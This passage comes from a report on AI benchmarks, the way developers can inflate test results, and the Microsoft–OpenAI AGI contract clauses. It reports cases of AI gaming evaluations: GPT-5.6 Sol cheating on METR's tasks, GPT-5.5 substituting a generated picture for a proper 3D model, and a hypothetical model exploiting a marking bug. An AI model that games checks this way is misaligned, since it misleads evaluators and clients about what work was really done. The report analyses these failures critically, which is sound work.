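The scores had risen considerably by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Its score corresponds to 35 passes, so it would still have 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. (Scale Labs' own leaderboard puts it at 15.8%.)

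Some of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% came from better testing conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, Fable 5 could spend $150 and the other new models $50. The new harness also had a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. A real business could do the same, so this is a reasonable way to test what AI can do, but it doesn't show how much the models alone improved.

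### Why the two tests disagree

The same models can have very different scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 high-earning occupations | Freelance projects from Upwork |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| What counts as success | A grader prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | The work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
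| GPT-5 | Just over 40% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.2 scored about 30 percentage points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but less than one point higher on the Remote Labor Index. Such different gains would be odd if both tests measured a single ability to do paid work.

The type of work probably explains much of this. Language models are good at documents and spreadsheets, which are common in the GDPval occupations. Many of the freelance projects require a video or a 3D model. The few successes included report writing and data retrieval, which are more like GDPval's tasks.

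Scores also depend on the rule for counting a success. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the client needs all of them, and a model gets each part right 90% of the time. If errors in different parts are unrelated, the whole project comes out right only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A grader who compares two reports can still prefer one with a mistake, particularly if the other has a mistake too. But the Remote Labor Index also compares AI work with a professional's, so its rule and GDPval's may differ less in practice than they seem to. Having the Remote Labor Index's evaluators mark a sample of GDPval's tasks by their own rule would help show how much the two differ.

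The two tests also involve different amounts of specialist software, and this affects the marking. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows this picture beside GPT-5.5's actual 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. When the Center tried using AI judges, they gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate almost three times as high as the human evaluators did.

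Project length may not be the explanation, although the freelance projects took people about four times as long on average. 新智元 reports that tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but that this pattern broke down on the Remote Labor Index. For example, a model that can handle a long data project may fail at a short animation.

### METR's time horizon

The link between length and difficulty holds better in software, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to put models on a single scale. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the curve that METR fits is

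P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and β is 1. The model would succeed at 89% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The time horizon says nothing about how long the model itself takes, and an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do a person's daily job.

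In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before Astra. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, about 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The estimates range from a little more than a working day to nearly seven working weeks.

An employer would normally count cheating as failure, just as the freelance evaluators wouldn't accept a good picture in place of a good 3D model. So 11.3 hours is the more useful estimate for anyone who wants to know what work Sol can be trusted with. That estimate may understate Sol's ability, though, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR has also said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher estimates are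 weak evidence even apart from the cheating.

### Do test results predict real output?

Existing tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of occupations and finds that they cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 12 of 89 healthcare occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. Mercor sells expert-made data to AI companies, so it benefits from demand for more benchmarks. Its map also leaves out private benchmarks and those that models have saturated. Even so, a sample this small can't show that AI outperforms people at "most" work.

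Some testers don't want a representative sample. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that AI's first trillion dollars of revenue will come from a few fields, such as chip design and finance, and that choosing tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake. The best model scores 12% on its benchmark, which deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Leaving them out is sensible for an investor who wants to know where AI will earn money, but it means the benchmark can't show whether a system meets the Charter's definition.

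Even an accurate success rate doesn't translate directly into extra output, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. With a single attempt, the expected time is

T = m + r + (1 − w) × H

where m is the model's time, r is the review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is how long the professional would take alone. Take a seven-hour task with an hour of review, and ignore the model's time. If w is 40%, the professional needs 5.2 hours on average and saves about a quarter of the time. If w is 2.5%, the average is 7.8 hours, so trying the model wastes time. The calculation also assumes that the professional notices every bad result, which the bathroom picture shows isn't always easy.

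Two studies from autumn 2026 looked at work inside a real organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the marking criteria. This is partial credit, so a chart that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need an employee to redo it.

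A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of six newer or competing models met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI had launched Astra in September as a model for "the most demanding professional work". The six models included the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the gap between benchmark success and acceptable work seems to be real. However, Epoch is a single small employer that does unusual work, and it judged the results itself. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks and that test makers prefer tasks that are easy to mark.

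OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. These findings fit better with clients using AI to attempt bigger projects than with AI simply replacing freelancers. But OpenAI has an interest in the answer, larger projects may be more likely to involve AI in the first place, and budgets don't show how much finished work clients received.

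Adoption would be better evidence than any benchmark, since an employer who keeps paying for AI work has presumably found it good enough, but that evidence comes late. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval partly to get an earlier signal. OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on $100 billion in profit as a test of AGI. Profit also comes late, and it depends on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do.

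A fairer test of the Charter's definition would apply Nilsson's idea to a random sample of jobs from the whole economy. The system would get the same incomplete instructions as a new employee, and the people who normally pay for the work would decide whether to accept it. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and the Center for AI Safety's trouble with AI judges suggests there is no cheap way to mark the results yet.

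## How can a developer's influence distort a test result?

OpenAI wrote GDPval and LifeVal and sells models that it tests on them. A developer in that position can get a flattering result without faking anything, by choosing the test, training its model towards it, setting the conditions or deciding which run to publish. If it owns the test or has a following, it can also influence who sees the questions and when people stop using them. Each choice may be reasonable, but outsiders often can't see how the developer made it.

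### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote a simpler version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. They call what people care about the goal (G) and the number that stands in for it the metric (M). In AI testing, G might be a model's ability in mathematics and M its score on a mathematics benchmark.

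Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. A score M is ability G plus error, so the model at the top of a table probably has both high ability and good luck. Its score will tend to fall on a second test. No test avoids this completely, because every test has some error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores fall outside the range in which anyone has checked the metric. Among medical students, those with higher exam marks may also take better care of patients. A language model that can recall nearly every textbook may outscore all the students, but the link between marks and care might not hold for scores that high.

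In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric by changing something that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic scorer may learn to reward length. A developer who trains a model against that scorer gets longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different aim. A tester wants to know how capable a model is, but the model's developer wants a high score and could get one by training on leaked questions. The model can also be the second party, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks.

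The damage these errors do depends on how large they can get. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if errors follow the normal bell curve, the effect is very weak, and a higher score still tends to mean more ability. If huge errors are common enough, higher scores can go with less ability among the top scorers. For example, if one model in fifty found a bug in the marking program that gave it full marks, those models would take the top places whatever their ability.

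### Choosing the test

A developer launching a model decides which results to put first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, notes that OpenAI highlighted mathematics in the opening paragraph of its launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, used a different mix of tasks. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the company's general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had improved at long pieces of knowledge work but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. Both mixes are defensible, but the independent one also depends on someone's choice of tasks. Four days after the launch, Astra and Fable 5.1 were level on Artificial Analysis's revised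 index.

Writing a new test gives a developer more control than picking from existing ones, because the developer also decides what a typical task looks like. This doesn't always favour the developer's own model. A rival's model came first in GDPval's initial results.

### Training towards the test

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from the site. They trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data and varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little.

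LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. This is a fair reason to question the size of the effect, but the contrast with other tasks is what one would expect if the model had mostly learned patterns specific to one test.

Developers did not have equal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of these models.

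A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for example by trying ten training methods and keeping whichever raises the score. OpenAI's use of LifeVal to improve its models could have involved either training on the questions or choosing methods this way.

### Choosing the conditions

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the harness can matter, and the number of attempts matters too. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, but not the same six. The two runs solved eight different problems between them, so the score rises to 17% if one success in two attempts is enough. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, labelled the 17% as the result of two attempts. Without that label, a reader would take the higher score as a sign of a better model.

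When OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025, it reported a FrontierMath score of 32%, but Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. The two organisations used different set-ups, which probably explains at least part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions other cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' tests.

### Publishing the best run

Even if the test and its conditions are fair, a developer can gain by testing many times and publishing once. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, all with a true level of 70%, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. One version on its own will usually score between 67% and 73%. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, so the best version will on average score

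70 + 1.87 × 3 = 75.6

It is no better than the other 19. The gain grows with the number of versions, though more and more slowly.

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

A single version has about a 5% chance of scoring 75% or more. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one reaches that score is about 62%. A rival with a better model, one with a true score of 73%, would usually lose to this developer if the rival ran the test only once.

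The gain disappears if the developer retests the winner on new questions and reports only the second score, which will average 70%. Using four times as many questions would also help, because it would roughly halve the random error and so reduce the gain from 5.6 points to about 2.8. In practice the versions also differ in ability, so the winner's published score reflects some real improvement as well as luck.

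### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Singh and colleagues analysed Chatbot Arena data covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and found that companies could test several private versions at once without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, while academic labs tested none.

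How much a company could gain is disputed. On Arena, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against the lower-scoring model. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

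Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. As LMArena pointed out, the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. A developer who publishes only the best of several scores exploits this noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then gain about 20 points before new votes came in.

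A gain of 10 or 20 points is much smaller than 100, but it can still change which developer's model ranks first. According to Stanford HAI, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in March 2026.

Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own product, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every developer could use it, and that it published a score only for the model a company released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the problem, because a company could still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

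Critics also accused Meta of testing a different version of Llama 4 from the one it released, and of possibly training on test questions. Meta denied wrongdoing. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Testing a different version is worse than selecting the luckiest one, because customers never get the model that was tested.

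By September 2025, LMArena had changed its rules. If a company tests a model before releasing it, the leaderboard marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This should remove most of the luck. LMArena also began listing retired models. It did not adopt two of the paper's main proposals, a ban on hiding scores and a low limit on private versions. A company can still learn privately which of its versions voters prefer, and readers don't find out how many it tried.

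### Astra's changing scores

OpenAI published its launch page for Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back up later that afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed, some of them more than once.

| | First version | Later on 3 September | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
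| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

A hallucination is an invented fact, so a lower rate is better. ExploitBench tests cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the page to show its best estimate of how the available models perform. OpenAI was considering returning Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. It wouldn't say why it had taken the page down, but said the reason was unrelated to the scores.

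Random variation explains some of the changes better than others. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Sol's score changed by one problem, then returned to its earlier value. Fable 5.1 seems to have gone from 36 solved problems to 32 and then 34, a larger change than "a few percentage points". Developers usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have switched between sources.

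The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed before publication. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, and the public page gave 99.9% (Forlini reports 99.99%). These match Astra's scores in ARC Prize's results at maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively. OpenAI disclosed that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning it published the best of several runs.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test and left out the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model, its settings and the marking are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a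 score to report what changed in the test.

The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. Most of the changes that favored Astra disappeared within about a day, and other changes helped its rivals. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical test, and Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. A short note beside each revised number would have let readers tell corrections from selective reporting, but OpenAI didn't provide any.

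### Who owns FrontierMath?

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems that models could not have seen. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support.

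In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. A member of Epoch AI's staff replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the funding. He added that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems.

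Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to announce OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it hadn't done so consistently.

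None of this shows that the o3 score was false. OpenAI staff said they hadn't used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The unequal access was a problem even if OpenAI kept its promise, because OpenAI could measure its progress on these questions as often as it liked and its rivals couldn't.

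Epoch AI strengthened its safeguards for the harder Tier 4 problems, which it added in 2025. It withheld from OpenAI both the questions and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five of those 20. Its success rate was 25% on the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 11% on the rest, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the problems it had. The numbers are small, the two groups may differ in difficulty, and no firm conclusion about o3 follows from the result. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Epoch AI had withheld some problems.

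Epoch AI also promised that in future projects it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start. The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had less control over SWE-bench, a public benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software and automated tests check the repairs. In 2024 it worked with the benchmark's creators to produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that professional programmers had checked. Companies began to quote it in nearly every launch. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to almost 100% in 2025. (This is relative to people. The share of problems that GPT-5.1 solved was about 76%.)

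In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, but later withdrew that recommendation.

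The flaws appear to be real, and Epoch AI has since rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" as well. The 59.4% figure describes only the problems OpenAI chose to audit. About 82 of those were flawed, or 16% of the full set. A model that had never seen the problems would be unlikely to score much above 84%, so a score near 100% would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

OpenAI can't stop others from using a public benchmark. But when a leading company stops reporting its score, readers can no longer compare its next model with its last one on that test. They also can't easily tell whether the company stopped because the test was broken, because the results were no longer useful to it, or both.

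### What developers contribute

Developers often know things about a test that its makers don't, because they run it thousands of times and can read every failure. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, found the settings that were lowering their model's score on ARC-AGI-3. An outsider who doesn't know how to set up a model may also underestimate what it can do, which matters if the test is meant to detect a dangerous ability.

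Even careful test makers need help finding errors in their tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Stanford HAI also cites error rates of up to 42% on other benchmarks, but its chart labels suggest that these rates cover only the 50 most suspicious questions on each test.

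Developers also contribute money. Expert-written problems are expensive, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI. If a rule had barred developer funding, FrontierMath might have been smaller or might never have been built.

Developers have more reason to look for errors that lower their models' scores than for errors that raise them. OpenAI audited problems that models failed, which is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct answers. This method can't find tests that accept wrong answers, because models pass those problems. Correcting only the first kind of error raises every model's score. A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the problems that models passed, chosen by someone other than the developer.

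### Matching protections to problems

No single safeguard covers every kind of influence, and most of them leave a gap.

| Developer's influence | Protection | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | An outsider picks the tests, or the developer names them before it has results | The outsider's choice may suit some models too |
| Training towards it | Private or newly written questions | A developer can still train on similar ones |
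| Choosing the conditions | The same tools, budget and number of attempts for everyone | One set-up may not bring out every model's ability |
| Choosing the run | The developer publishes every run, or retests the winner on fresh questions | Outsiders may not know how many runs there were |
| Owning or retiring it | Public funding terms, withheld problems, and continued scores on the old test | Test makers still depend on their funders |

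Keeping questions private is the most popular protection, but it makes errors harder to find. FrontierMath's mistakes lasted about a year and a half, perhaps partly because so few people could read the problems. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that when an evaluator hides part of its procedure, outsiders have to trust it. Stanford HAI describes a proposal to spread this trust more widely. A community would govern the tests and supervise them like exams, with new questions and a delay before anyone sees the results.

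*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids the trade-off by using 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved when Adamczewski and Bloom chose them in August 2026. Everyone can read the problems, but there is no answer key to leak. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI gives every model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so a developer can't publish the best of several attempts. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

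This protection wears off as problems are solved, and people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI checks that each model's training data ends before the first solution appeared. The method also requires problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and few jobs in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index are like that.

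## What happened when AGI became a contract term?

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies changed how they would decide this at least twice, and in April 2026 they stopped tying their payments to it.

OpenAI and Microsoft kept most of the wording of their agreements secret. They published short summaries in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and the full 2019 contract became public during a trial in 2026. Outsiders know about the 2023 version only from press reports.

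| Version | Who decided | Test | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Future models | Announcement, trial exhibit and press reports |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement on profits | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Future models, though reports differ | Press reports |
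| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Unpublished | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue and research methods | Published summary |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing | Published summary |

Until the last version, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

### A licence to "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI said in the announcement that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The limit to pre-AGI technology fitted OpenAI's structure at the time, in which a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone controlled the business, and investors could earn only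 a capped return.

According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. It therefore left the same questions open, such as whether "most" refers to tasks, workers or wages.

OpenAI's board had the power to fill those gaps. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if the board had declared AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, writes that OpenAI alone could decide, and that Microsoft reportedly worried it would declare AGI too early based on one impressive model. Futurism relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought his company was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted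 that anyone could reach it. Both may have been sincere, but neither was well placed to judge because each man's view suited his own company.

The board never used this power, and it had good reasons not to. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing. Microsoft had also contributed 85% of the investors' capital, which according to GeekWire gave it an effective veto over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed Microsoft's consent. Declaring AGI would have antagonised Microsoft, so the clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as a threat than it would have been if invoked.

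### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an unpublished agreement that the companies had signed in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the definition based on work rather than a replacement.

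In WIRED in 2025, the journalist Steven Levy described a two-part determination. The board would first decide whether a model was AGI in the Charter's sense, and Microsoft could object only by suing. The board would then decide whether the model was "sufficient AGI", meaning that it could generate the profits. Microsoft had to agree to this second decision but couldn't refuse unreasonably. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the clause would have been much less dangerous to Microsoft than other reports suggest.

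The $100 billion figure came from the caps on investors' returns, not from any measure of what machines could do. If the investors had negotiated caps twice as high, AGI would have required twice the profit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion. Nobody seems to have shown that the two figures are connected, but they are close enough to suggest that the test worked like the repayment of a loan, with Microsoft keeping its access until OpenAI's technology could pay the full agreed return.

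This protected Microsoft well against an early declaration of AGI, because OpenAI was losing money in 2024 and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*, Thurrott calls the clause "decidedly in Microsoft's favor" and asks why the companies didn't just write a profit condition without mentioning AGI.

Profit is an attractive test because accountants can check it. They have detailed rules for counting a company's income and costs, so two auditors examining the same books should get similar answers. No such rules exist for deciding whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work.

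But the reported test depended on the ability to generate profits, which someone would have to forecast. If OpenAI predicted that a new model would earn $10 billion a year for ten years, the total would be $100 billion, and the model would pass. If Microsoft expected rivals to catch up and end those profits after four years, the total would be $40 billion, and the model would fail. An accountant could check the arithmetic but couldn't settle which forecast was right. Microsoft would also have had to argue, awkwardly, that a company in which it had invested $13 billion was less promising than its managers claimed.

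Profits that a company has already earned would be easier to verify, but they are still a poor measure of intelligence. If two companies had identical models, but one had no competitors and the other competed with a free alternative, only the first would be likely to make $100 billion. A company that gave away a system as capable as a person would never pass the test. OpenAI's own accounts show that profit can lag far behind revenue, which rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025 while the company still expected years of losses.

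### The expert panel

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement as part of OpenAI's restructuring. According to Microsoft's (2025) summary, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify the declaration.

Microsoft would have lost less from a verified declaration than before. It would have given up its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, which was due to end in 2030 anyway. But it would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, which is far easier to measure than general intelligence.

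OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early. Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If that percentage applied to all revenue, Microsoft's share of $20 billion in annual revenue would be about $4 billion.

Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration, but under the published terms it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. Nobody else could start the process under those terms, so OpenAI could delay it indefinitely, even if most experts thought the company had built AGI.

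The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the companies for not disclosing the panel's members, its criteria or a clear definition of AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. So the contract contained a definition, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the 2019 wording, the profit test or something else.

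If a panel has no published criteria for AGI, whoever appoints its members can predict much of the verdict. Psychologists might reject any system that can't store new memories, while economists might care only about paid work. Independence protects against members with a stake in the outcome, but independent experts can still disagree on the definition. Someone also has to decide what evidence the members see, whether they may test the model themselves, and what happens if they are split. According to Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, the arrangement "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

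There is a reasonable case for a panel, though, because fixed tests of AI go out of date quickly. If the companies had made a score of 90% on Winograd's sentences the condition in the 2019 contract, a language model would have met it the same year. A panel can ignore a test that no longer means much. The companies could have kept this flexibility and still published the panel's definition and rules of evidence, so that they argued about what counts as AGI before either knew whom the answer would favour.

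### Amazon's redacted condition

OpenAI and Microsoft issued their February statement the same day Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and said the other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met".

GeekWire found more detail in Amazon's filings with the US financial regulator. Amazon can buy the remaining shares at any time, but it must buy them if OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon has five business days to buy after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the definition of that event is blacked out in the filing. The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* had raised the possibility that AGI was one of the conditions.

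Altman told the broadcaster CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His statement doesn't rule out AGI as a condition in the Amazon deal, because Amazon's condition would make a payment start. If the undisclosed event is AGI, OpenAI would again gain from declaring it early, this time through a payment from Amazon. No public document appears to settle whether the event is AGI. Amazon's obligation ends on 31 December 2028 if neither event has happened by then.

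### Dates instead of AGI

Microsoft (2026) announced new terms on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

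The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. They are very likely right, since every right and payment in the summary now either has a fixed date or is unconditional, but the full contract isn't public.

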